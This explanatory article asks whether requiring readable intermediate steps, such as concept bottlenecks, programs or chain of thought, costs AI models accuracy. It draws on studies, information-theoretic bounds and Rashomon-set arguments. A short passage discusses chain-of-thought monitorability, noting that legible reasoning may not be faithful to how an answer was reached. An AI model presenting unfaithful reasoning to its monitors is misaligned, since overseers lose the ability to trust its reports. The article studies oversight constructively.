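# Does Requiring Human-Readable Intermediate Steps Make AI Models Less Accurate?

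## What is a readable intermediate step?

An AI system usually turns its input into an answer through a long series of numerical operations that no person can follow. Before answering, some systems must also produce something a person can read, such as a list of named findings, a computer program, a formal proof or a passage of written reasoning. A *readable step* is an intermediate output whose meaning a person can state and check. Designers want such steps so that people can find and correct mistakes. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for at least 25 years about whether requiring them makes the answers worse.

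Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from x-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale by assessing particular signs, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict this grade in two ways, using 36,369 examples from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which compiles data on patients at risk. One network predicted the grade directly from the pixels, $\hat{y} = h(x)$, where $x$ is the image. Another predicted ten clinical findings from the pixels, and a small additional network then computed the grade from those ten numbers alone. This second method is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image to the findings and $f$ maps the findings to the grade.

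The ten findings are the readable step. Because $f$ receives nothing else, they also form a *bottleneck*, a design in which the answer may depend on the input only through the readable step. The network that goes straight from pixels to grade is the *unrestricted model*, which the literature often calls a black box. The *accuracy cost* of the readable step is then

$$\text{accuracy cost} = \text{accuracy of unrestricted model} - \text{accuracy of restricted model},$$

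with the data, the computing power and the underlying network as equal as the experimenter can make them. The cost can be negative. On a scale that ran from 0 to 3, the direct network of Koh and colleagues had a root-mean-square error (roughly, the size of a typical miss) of 0.441, and their best networks with a bottleneck had 0.418. The readable design gave slightly better grades.

The ten findings suit this task unusually well because radiologists use them to assign the grade. In other tasks, a list of findings often leaves out something the answer depends on. A common remedy is to add a *side channel*, which is any route by which information reaches the answer without appearing in the readable step. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes the general form, in which one function computes the concepts $c$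 from the input, another computes extra information $z$ from the same input, and the final predictor receives both. The extra information usually restores the accuracy of an unrestricted model, whatever the concepts are, but it can also leave the concepts unused. In one of the paper's examples, a single side-channel neuron already holds the correct label, and a simple linear layer copies it to the output. The prediction then doesn't depend on the named concepts, even though the last layer's arithmetic is easy to follow.

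There are three kinds of readable steps. Concepts are named properties of the input, like the findings in the x-ray. Programs, plans and proofs are formal objects that other software can run or check. For example, a language model might answer a question about loan interest by writing a few lines of code, which an interpreter then runs. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a language model generates before its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this for the company's reasoning models.

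These families differ greatly in how strongly the answer depends on the intermediate step. When an interpreter runs a program to compute the answer, it receives only the program, so everything that determines the answer must be in the program. A language model that writes out its reasoning still has access to the original question and to internal vectors from earlier in the computation when it produces the answer. Information from either source can affect the answer without passing through the text, so the text may account for the answer fully, partly, or not at all.

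### Readable form and actual use

A readable list of findings is an intermediate step only if the network uses it to compute the grade. As a control, Koh and colleagues trained a network that predicted the findings and the grade in parallel from shared layers. If a radiologist corrected "bone spur" on that network's list, the grade would not change.

A subtler failure can occur inside a true bottleneck. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined models that identify bird species through attributes such as "curved beak". The "curved beak" score may respond to cues about the species elsewhere in the photograph, and the final layer then learns to use it as evidence of species. If a person inspects the beak and corrects the score, the new value doesn't mean what the final layer learned the score to mean. When the researchers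 covered the relevant part of the bird, the scores of one popular kind of concept model barely changed. The extra information about the answer in such a score is called *leakage*.

High accuracy on the readable step does not rule this out. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) reports a bottleneck for detecting pain in sheep's faces whose concept scores were right about 80% of the time, but rejects that figure as evidence that the network had learned the concepts. A network can be right about a rare sign most of the time by always reporting that it is absent.

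*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) draws the same distinction for text. It separates legible reasoning, which a person can follow, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its answer. Current evidence does not establish that written reasoning is faithful, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run. The survey also notes that OpenAI shows users of its reasoning models a summary of the reasoning and withholds the original text, which puts readers even further from whatever produced the answer.

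### The dispute over a trade-off

The best-known argument that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that the two *necessarily* conflict. She claimed that they often don't, mainly for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns record things like age, debt or the number of previous arrests. Her examples came from criminal justice, credit scoring and power grid maintenance, and she included bird photographs as an example outside structured data.

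In the criminal-justice example, the task was to predict whether a person in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. A learning algorithm produced three rules, which predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. These rules did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors and that US courts rely on in bail and parole decisions. The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence for Rudin's point, though. By her own account, experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is complicated. Better evidence comes from the studies she cites in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well across many types of crime.

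Her credit example is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, which asked entrants for a black box and a separate explanation of it. A team that included Rudin instead entered an additive model, in which each factor adds a separate amount to the score, and found no difference in performance. For the bird photographs, she pointed to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow. These were "approximately as accurate" as the ordinary networks they were derived from.

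In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) specifies more precisely where her earlier claim applies. She separates noisy problems, where identical inputs can have different outcomes, from problems where the input determines the outcome. For example, two people with the same record may behave differently after release, whereas a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She expects simple models to match complex ones on noisy problems, arguing that noisy data allow many equally good models. She grants that enormously complex networks dominate in vision and language.

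That concession covers most of the systems at issue here, so her evidence applies to them only in part. She also asks for a fully readable model, and a person can read her three rules from end to end. In the x-ray model, a person can read the ten findings, but the network that extracts them from pixels is as opaque as any other. Requiring a readable step is less demanding than requiring a readable model, and could well reduce accuracy less.

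The classic statement of the view Rudin set out to rebut is *Statistical Modeling* (2001), an essay by the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman. He compared single decision trees, whose sequence of questions anyone can follow, with random forests, which combine the votes of a hundred or so slightly different trees. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors on all ten of his data sets. In recognising letters, its error rate was 3.4%, against 12.4% for the tree. On diabetes data the gap was much smaller, 24.2% against 25.3%, roughly as one would expect from Rudin's distinction, since the identity of a letter is far more certain than a medical outcome.

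Rudin objects to the comparison itself. Breiman grew his single trees with CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses its questions by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. Newer algorithms do search for it, so Breiman's figures measure the accuracy lost by using CART trees, and may overstate the loss from using single trees in general. Breiman still thought people should try to understand their models. He advised them to pursue accuracy first and then extract information from the accurate model, because he thought people learn little about the world from a readable account of a poor model.

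Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues more broadly from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that structure supplied by people helps at first, then stops helping, and finally loses to general methods of search and learning that can use more computation. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges. Sutton sees the underlying mistake as planning as though available computing power will stay constant.

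Early concept models fit Sutton's pattern. Koh and colleagues recount that systems from 2009, which recognised faces and animals through named attributes, fell behind neural networks trained to go directly from input to answer. If Sutton is right, a readable step that doesn't reduce accuracy at today's scale may still reduce it at a larger one, and a single experiment with a small network cannot exclude that. But his examples concern people telling machines *how* to solve a problem. The x-ray model takes only the names and labels of ten findings from people and learns the rest. Written reasoning is even further from what Sutton criticises, because a model that writes at length before answering uses more computation on the question, which he recommends.

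### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Safety researchers care how much performance is lost by requiring readable steps because the loss affects what developers will build. A system that people can inspect is much more likely to be adopted if it is not much weaker than its rivals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "safety tax" for the capability and convenience lost by using a safety technique, and argues that developers are more likely to implement techniques with a low safety tax. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses human-legible reasoning as its example, because agents that explain themselves might be slower. It asks developers to reduce such drawbacks and measure them on realistic tasks, and notes that chain of thought can improve both performance and oversight. Rudin would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever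 an interpretable model performs as well. Under such a rule, whether a company could sell a black box for those decisions would depend on the measured difference in accuracy.

An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the readable step alone should keep the training and test examples, the starting network, the amount of computing and the tuning effort the same for both models. The experimenter should also control for the extra labels a concept model learns from, ten per image in the x-ray case, which are easy to overlook and might improve any network that received them. Koh and colleagues ran controls that separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the readable step. The ranges below are two standard deviations over repeated runs.

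| Network | Trained on the findings? | Grade computed only from the findings? | Error on x-ray grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a ten-unit layer | No | No | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Standard, without that layer | No | No | 0.443 ± 0.008 |
| Findings and grade in parallel | Yes | No | 0.425 ± 0.010 |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | Yes | Yes | 0.418 ± 0.004 |

The two standard networks differ only in the narrow layer that a bottleneck needs, and their errors are practically the same, so the narrowing did no harm by itself. The parallel network had the extra labels but no bottleneck, and it achieved 0.016 of the 0.023 improvement over the standard network. The remaining 0.007 is within the variation between runs. The full table supports the conclusion that the labels helped and the bottleneck did no harm on this task. The first and last rows alone could suggest that forcing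 the answer through the findings had made the network better.

Many published comparisons lack such controls. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare the older CART algorithm with a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the difference. She also recalls years of papers reporting tiny gains that could have come from different preprocessing, or from repeating runs until the desired result appeared, at a time when researchers did not publish their code. Such errors can favour either interpretable or uninterpretable models.

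The work on sheep tested every model on the same five divisions of the data, so the scores can be compared directly. It measured agreement with the true pain level by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The bottleneck scored 0.524, a model with residual attention 0.578, and a plain encoder with no explanation 0.609. The bottleneck was therefore about 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the other two, but the stated uncertainty on the individual scores is between 0.05 and 0.08, and the plain encoder also lacks the method's graph structure. It is plausible that the bottleneck reduces agreement, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

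A fair comparison also requires checking that the readable step has kept its meaning. *Clarity* (2026), a study of concept models that use only a few concepts per prediction, points out that a model could be almost perfectly accurate even if none of the concepts it selects are correct for the image. Such a model would lose almost no accuracy, but its intermediate step would no longer be meaningful.

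Comparing models on fixed data also has a drawback, because it leaves out the gains from using a readable model to correct the data. Rudin encountered this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, which included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts dating back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, her team's algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came after power engineers read the simple models, spotted false assumptions and helped the team repair the data set.

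## When must a readable step lose information?

When a network replaces an x-ray with a list of ten findings, it discards almost everything in the image. This makes the answer worse only if the discarded information would have helped predict it. Information theory makes this condition exact, but for the best accuracy any model could reach with unlimited data and computation. The accuracy loss an experimenter measures can therefore be larger or smaller than the theoretical loss.

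### Mutual information

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct answer and $C$ the readable step, which a network computes from $X$. Entropy measures how uncertain a person is about $Y$ before seeing anything:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y).$$

Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

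Seeing the input usually reduces this uncertainty, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average amount that remains. *Mutual information* is the size of the reduction, $I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$. It is zero when the input and the answer are independent. Conditional mutual information, $I(Y;X\mid C)$, is the further reduction from seeing the input when the readable step is already known.

Anyone who has $X$ can compute $C$ from it, so $C$ adds nothing to $X$, and $H(Y\mid X,C) = H(Y\mid X)$. It follows that

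$$I(Y;X\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid X) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;C).$$

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so $I(Y;C)$ can't exceed $I(Y;X)$. This result, the data processing inequality, means that processing the input can't add information about the answer.

Log-loss is a common way of scoring models that report probabilities. A model that gave probability $q$ to the correct answer receives a penalty of $-\ln q$, which is 0.105 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest average penalty, which is $H(Y\mid X)$ for a model with the whole input and $H(Y\mid C)$ for a model with only the readable step. Forcing the answer through the readable step therefore raises the best achievable log-loss by exactly $I(Y;X\mid C)$.

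When this quantity is zero, statisticians call $C$ *sufficient*, meaning that the input adds no information about the answer once the readable step is known. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) prove in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* that using a sufficient step doesn't worsen the best achievable result under any rule for scoring errors, while using an insufficient step worsens it under at least one.

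Accuracy is only one such rule, and a step can lose information without lowering accuracy. Suppose that half of all patients have a 90% chance of a disease and the other half a 60% chance, and that the readable step doesn't distinguish the two groups. With or without the distinction, the most accurate policy is to predict the disease for everybody, which is right 75% of the time. The lowest achievable log-loss still rises from 0.499 to 0.562 nats, because a model without the distinction has to give every patient a 75% chance. A surgeon who operated only when the chance exceeded 80% would need to know which group each patient was in.

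### From information to accuracy

Let $A^*_X$ be the highest accuracy that any model could reach from the input, and $A^*_C$ the highest that any model could reach from the readable step alone. Györfi and colleagues show that, with information in nats,

$$0 \le A^*_X - A^*_C \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;X\mid C)}.$$

They give a short proof, which they credit to Or Ordentlich. They start with the most accurate unrestricted model and replace each input with another chosen at random from all the inputs that have the same value of $C$. The replacement is related to the correct answer only through $C$, so the model can now do no better than the best model that sees only $C$. The swap therefore lowers its accuracy by at least $A^*_X - A^*_C$.

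The swap also can't change the accuracy by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and swapped data. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here the divergence is $I(Y;X\mid C)$, which gives the bound.

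The square root makes the guarantee weak for small losses. To be sure of losing at most one percentage point of accuracy, a designer would have to show that the readable step loses at most 0.0002 nats, which is far too little to measure reliably on most real data. The bound can also be loose. In the patient example, the readable step loses 0.063 nats, so the bound permits a drop of 18 points, but the actual drop is zero. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) derives alternative bounds from other measures of the difference between distributions, and gives numerical examples in which these are tighter. It also allows the intermediate variable to be a randomly degraded version of the input, which still can't lower the best achievable loss.

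### Missing concepts and badly predicted concepts

In a simple example, each photograph shows a zebra, tiger, horse or lion, all equally likely. Two yes-or-no concepts, stripes and hooves, identify the animal. Zebras have both, tigers have only stripes, horses have only hooves, and lions have neither. We assume that a good unrestricted model can name the animal in every photograph.

If the final predictor receives both concepts and they are always right, it is right every time. If the designer leaves stripes off the list, the predictor receives only whether the animal has hooves, so it must guess between two animals and is right half the time. Suppose instead that the list includes both concepts, but the network predicts each as a hard score, a plain yes or no, that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both scores are then right in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of photographs.

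| What the final predictor receives | Best accuracy | Information lost (nats) | Largest accuracy loss under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts, always right | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Hooves only, always right | 50% | 0.693 | 59 points |
| Both concepts, each right 90% of the time | 81% | 0.650 | 57 points |

The two faulty designs lose almost the same amount of information, but their accuracies differ by 31 points. Omitting stripes leaves two animals exactly tied, while unreliable scores still leave one animal as the clear best guess, with the lost information appearing as moderate doubt about it. An estimate of lost information is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless it is close to zero.

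The two faults also have different remedies. Better concept detectors, each right 99% of the time, would raise the third design to 98%, but no improvement to the hooves detector can help a model with no stripes concept. A person who corrected the hooves score would raise the third design from 81% to 90% and leave the second at 50%. A designer can't tell from low final accuracy alone which fault is responsible. One way to find out is to train and test the final predictor on the true concept values. If accuracy stays low, the list is missing something or the predictor is too weak.

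Small errors on individual concepts can add up. If an answer depended on twenty concepts, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, all twenty would be right only 12% of the time. Real lists often contain overlapping concepts, which helps. With three independent scores for stripes and three for hooves, taking the majority for each would raise accuracy on the four animals to 94%. If the errors on stripes and hooves always fell on the same photographs, accuracy would be 90% even without voting. Average concept accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate the final answer can be. Using soft scores instead of hard ones would preserve the network's uncertainty about each concept, but it also leaves more room for leakage.

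### Measuring whether a list is complete

In principle, a designer could test sufficiency directly. Györfi and colleagues construct a test that, under mild conditions, makes only finitely many mistakes as the data grow. It divides the possible inputs, answers and readable steps into small cells and compares how often examples fall into them. The number of examples has to grow faster than the number of cells, and splitting each of just 100 input values into two ranges produces about $10^{30}$ cells, so the test is impractical for photographs.

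Researchers who work with concepts usually compare accuracies instead. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a *completeness score* for this purpose. They start with a trained reference network $f$ and split it in two. The lower part turns the input into an internal vector, and the upper part $h$ turns that vector into an answer. A concept is a direction in the space of internal vectors, and its score measures how strongly the input's vector points that way. A new mapping $g$ then converts the concept scores $v_c(x)$ back into an internal vector, from which the unchanged upper part computes an answer. The completeness score is

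$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\big] - a_r}.$$

The first term of the numerator is the accuracy with the best possible mapping $g$, the first term of the denominator is the accuracy of the reference network, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If the reference network is right 90% of the time, the concepts allow 82%, and guessing among ten classes gives 10%, then

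$$\eta = \frac{0.82 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.9.$$

The concepts recover nine tenths of the reference network's advantage over guessing.

A high score can reflect a weak reference network. The same concepts would score 0.97 against a network with 84% accuracy, but 0.85 against one with 95% accuracy. A list of concepts that looked nearly complete when it was published can therefore look much less complete after someone trains a better network on the same task.

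The score also depends on how powerful the mapping is. Yeh and colleagues define it with the best possible mapping, but in practice they train a small network with 500 hidden units. This choice matters in one of their examples, where several concepts are independent coin flips and the answer is yes when an odd number of them are true. With all the concepts, a good enough mapping recovers the answer perfectly. With one missing, the rest predict the answer no better than guessing, so the score falls from 1 to 0, even if the list still has nineteen concepts out of twenty. Suppose instead that there are only two concepts, both on the list, and a single linear layer has to compute the answer. It can be right on at most three of the four combinations, so the score would be 0.5 even though the list contains all the necessary information.

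A powerful mapping can cause the opposite error. Yeh and colleagues keep a separate score for each concept in each part of an image. In their example, one layer of a standard image network has 49 overlapping parts, so ten concepts would produce 490 real numbers. A powerful mapping might find patterns in these numbers that no reader would associate with the ten names. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: a set of concepts can score highly even when people can't make sense of them, which may mean that the network relies on something hard to explain.

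A perfect score shows only that accuracy matches the reference. The readable step that merged the two groups of patients would score 1, although it loses information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses the stricter definition, under which a list is complete only if $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is close to zero. He argues that real lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. For instance, it is hard to recognise reptiles using a list that leaves out "scales".

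He also points out that models with automatically generated concepts tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, and infers that their concept lists lack information. This inference is weaker, because unreliable concept scores or an overly simple final layer would produce the same gap even with a complete list. His more general claim is still plausible, since a list written in advance is unlikely to include every visual detail that separates two hundred species of birds.

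### Why a restriction can help when data are limited

So far the comparison has been between the best possible models. A trained model falls short of its best possible accuracy by some amount, $s_X$ for the unrestricted model and $s_C$ for the restricted one. The accuracy cost that an experimenter measures is therefore

$$(A^*_X - A^*_C) - (s_X - s_C).$$

The first bracket is never negative, but the measured loss in performance can be, if the unrestricted model falls further short of its best possible performance than the restricted model does of its own. This explains how the x-ray network of Koh and colleagues could grade slightly better with a bottleneck without contradicting the data processing inequality.

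Limited data is a common reason for such a shortfall. A model with many adjustable weights changes a lot when trained on a different sample, and statisticians call the resulting error variance. A model restricted to a few concepts has fewer weights to estimate, so its variance is lower. But it may have bias, which is error that would remain even with unlimited data because the concepts leave something out.

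Linear regression shows the exchange in numbers. Suppose that a model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of $d$ features, that it learns the weights from $n$ examples by least squares, and that the noise in each example has variance $\sigma^2$. At the training inputs, its average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is $\sigma^2 d/n$. A model that uses only $k$ concepts has an error of $\sigma^2 k/n + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error from what the concepts miss. The restricted model is better whenever

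$$n < \frac{\sigma^2 (d-k)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 512 features, 50 concepts, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the restricted and unrestricted models have equal error at 4,620 examples. The restricted model has the lower error at 1,000 examples (0.15 against 0.51) but the higher error at 10,000 (0.105 against 0.051). If the concepts miss nothing, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the restricted model has the lower error for any amount of data, though the gap shrinks towards zero as the data grows.

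This calculation assumes that the concept scores come free. If a network has to learn them from the same small data set, the errors in those scores count against the restricted model. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, avoid the problem by taking both the features and the concept scores from CLIP, an existing model that represents images and text in a common space. For a linear target without noise, squared error and inputs spread evenly in all directions, they state the following result for $k$ concepts:

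$$R_C = \left(1 - \frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)R_X + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon.$$

Here $R_X$ and $R_C$ are the expected errors of the unrestricted and the concept-based model, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the part of the true relationship that the concepts don't capture. The first term shrinks as the list of concepts gets shorter. The second term grows with the number of examples, so omitted concepts matter more in large data sets. A designer should use a short list when data are scarce and add concepts as data increase. Results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, followed this pattern.

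The formula seems to understate the benefit of a good list, so its exact coefficients deserve some caution. If a single concept fully determines the answer, one example is enough to learn its weight, and the error should drop to zero. But with $n = k = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula leaves nearly all of the unrestricted error. The recommendation doesn't depend on those coefficients, because ordinary regression leads to the same recommendation.

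Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar turn this theory into a procedure for choosing concepts. A language model proposes concepts suited to the task. The procedure discards any concept whose score hardly varies across the images, since it can't help tell them apart. It keeps a new concept only if adding it reduces the error on held-out examples. This check also removes redundant concepts, which add variance without reducing bias. Unreliable scores are another reason to drop a concept. In a linear model, noise in one concept's score shrinks that concept's weight towards zero and distorts the weights of correlated concepts. If the noise varies as much as the true concept does, a model with that concept alone would learn half the correct weight.

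A restriction can also help when conditions change after training. Suppose most dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and most cats are indoors. The background then carries information about the answer, so a list that omits it is incomplete by the standard of $I(Y;X\mid C)$. But if the model is later given photographs of indoor dogs, the background will mislead it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove, again for linear models, that the resulting bias is proportional to the overlap between the concepts and the misleading feature. In their experiments with cats and dogs, they checked by hand that the list contained no concepts about the surroundings, and the concept model's advantage grew as the training set became more unbalanced. That advantage depended partly on their knowing which feature would mislead the model.

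In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) deliberately narrowed the bottleneck by adding a training penalty on the information that concept scores carry about the input. On aPY, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the penalty raised one standard concept model's accuracy from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an unrestricted network. Results were mixed on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, where several models became slightly worse. The researchers attribute the gains to better performance on new examples and derive a bound under which a sufficiently mild penalty should help. The comparison slightly favours their method because they selected the best settings for the penalty. The penalty can't raise the ceiling $A^*_C$, so the gains must come from a smaller shortfall $s_C$.

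### The Rashomon set

Rudin's expectation that simple models will match complex ones on noisy problems rests on a different argument, which she developed with Lesia Semenova and other colleagues. Breiman had borrowed the title of the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, to describe data that many different models fit about equally well. The *Rashomon set* is the collection of all such models. For a class of models $F$ with error $L$ and a small tolerance $\theta$, it is

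$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le \min_{f' \in F} L(f') + \theta\}.$$

If the Rashomon set is large, it may well include a model simple enough to read. It is certain to include a simple model if two conditions hold. First, every model in the class has a simple model within distance $r$ of it, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. Second, the Rashomon set contains some model together with every model within distance $r$ of it. The simple model near that central model then belongs to the set, so at least one simple model is nearly as accurate as the best.

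The important assumption is that every model in the class is close to a simple one. This is plausible for a table of criminal records, where short rules about age and previous offences can approximate many complicated formulas. The set must also include many models that make different predictions. Countless settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, and having more of them doesn't make the set more likely to include a readable model. The models must also be nearly equal in accuracy on new cases, because many models can look equally good on a sample too small to separate them. Proving that a simple model exists doesn't provide a way to find it.

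A fixed list of concepts breaks the assumption about closeness. Every model behind a bottleneck must give the same answer to any two inputs with the same concept values, and most functions of a photograph are far from meeting this condition. Suppose the only concept available for the four animals is hooves. Many networks could name all four correctly using, for instance, stripes on the legs, stripes on the back or the shape of the head. The Rashomon set is therefore huge, but it contains no model that uses hooves alone, because the best such model is right only half the time. With a fixed list, the loss of accuracy depends on what the list leaves out, not on the size of the Rashomon set.

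Rudin's observation about noise also applies to fixed lists, but for a different reason. Suppose that a yes-or-no answer depends on one missing concept and that, without it, both answers are equally likely. If the answer always matches the concept, a model that has the concept reaches 100% accuracy and a model without it reaches 50%. If the answer matches only 60% of the time, the accuracies are 60% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10. Noise leaves less information to lose, so an incomplete list lowers accuracy less when predicting rearrest than when identifying an animal. The example also shows that the square-root bound is sometimes nearly exact, since it allows a loss of at most 10.03 points in the 60% case.

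The Rashomon argument is more relevant if the designer can choose the list. An algorithm that searches thousands of possible lists has many more readable models to choose from than one limited to ten findings fixed in advance. The search can still fail, because every candidate concept needs a name that people understand and a detector that recognises it reliably.

### Information and computation

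Mutual information doesn't measure how hard an answer is to compute. A large number fully determines its prime factors, so in information theory it contains all the information about them, even if no computer could find them in a reasonable time. The data processing inequality compares ideal predictors that have unlimited computing power.

Real models have limited computation, and a readable step can change how much they need. For example, when a language model has to multiply two eight-digit numbers, the question already determines the product, so a program the model writes from the question can't add information about it. But an interpreter that runs the program will multiply the numbers exactly, whereas the model might get the product wrong if it answered directly. The program can therefore improve accuracy by reducing the shortfall $s_C$, without changing the ceiling. A readable step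 can also lower accuracy without losing necessary information. In the example with two coin flips, the concepts contained everything necessary, but the linear layer was too simple to use them.

A program that looks up a fact in a database adds information that was not in the question. The readable step is then no longer a function of $X$ alone, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit the result. To measure the effect of the readable step itself, an experimenter would have to give the unrestricted model access to the same database.

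## How accurate are models built on human-annotated concepts?

In 2009, two research groups built image classifiers around attributes that people could name. Neeraj Kumar and colleagues used attributes to recognise faces, and Christoph Lampert and colleagues used them to recognise kinds of animal that did not appear in the training photographs. For example, a system that has learned what stripes and hooves look like from other animals can identify a zebra from a description. Koh and colleagues recount that after networks that predict labels directly overtook these classifiers, researchers came to see a trade-off between accuracy and the use of concepts, and concept models remained popular mainly for tasks with very few examples of each category.

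The early classifiers' lower accuracy was weak evidence against using concepts, because the newer networks also differed from them in many other ways. In 2020, Koh and colleagues made a closer comparison possible with the *concept bottleneck model*. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty when a unit's output differs from the human label for its concept. Later layers receive only those units' outputs. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

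### Three ways to train the model

The part of the network that predicts the concepts, $g$, and the part that predicts the answer from them, $f$, can be trained separately or together. *Independent* training trains $g$ to predict the human concept labels and $f$ to predict the answer from those same labels. On a new image, however, $f$ receives $g$'s imperfect predictions, which it wasn't trained on. *Sequential* training avoids this mismatch by training $g$ first and then training $f$ on $g$'s predictions, so $f$ can learn to give less weight to concepts that $g$ predicts unreliably.

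*Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts, and $c_{ij}$ is the human label for concept $j$ in image $i$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. As it approaches zero, training ignores the concept labels and produces an unrestricted model with a narrow layer. As it grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training. In between, the network can bend the meaning of a concept a little if this improves the answer. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the most accurate answers while still predicting the concepts well, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

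### Results on x-rays and birds

The x-ray task was the knee grading described earlier, which used ten findings. The bird task was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The ranges in the table are again two standard deviations.

| Network | Error on x-ray grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
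| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% ± 1.2 |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3% ± 0.6 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| Unrestricted | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% ± 0.8 |
| Concepts and answer in parallel | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2% ± 0.2 |

Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models "competitive" on both tasks. On x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the unrestricted model, although the gain from independent training was well within the variation between runs. On birds, they were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate, and the worst of the three made 39% more mistakes than the unrestricted model. Koh and colleagues acknowledge "some trade-off" on birds in a caption.

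The network that predicted concepts and species in parallel, without a bottleneck, had the lowest error on birds. The concept labels alone therefore reduced the error by 1.3 points. The bottleneck models' error was 3.7 to 8.1 points higher than that of this network, which used the same labels, and this gap is a better estimate of how much the bottleneck itself increased the error.

Part of the joint model's advantage on birds depended on passing raw scores, which can be any real number, to its final layer. When the researchers converted these scores to probabilities first, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The conversion is reversible, so it discards no information, and they suspect it made the network harder to train.

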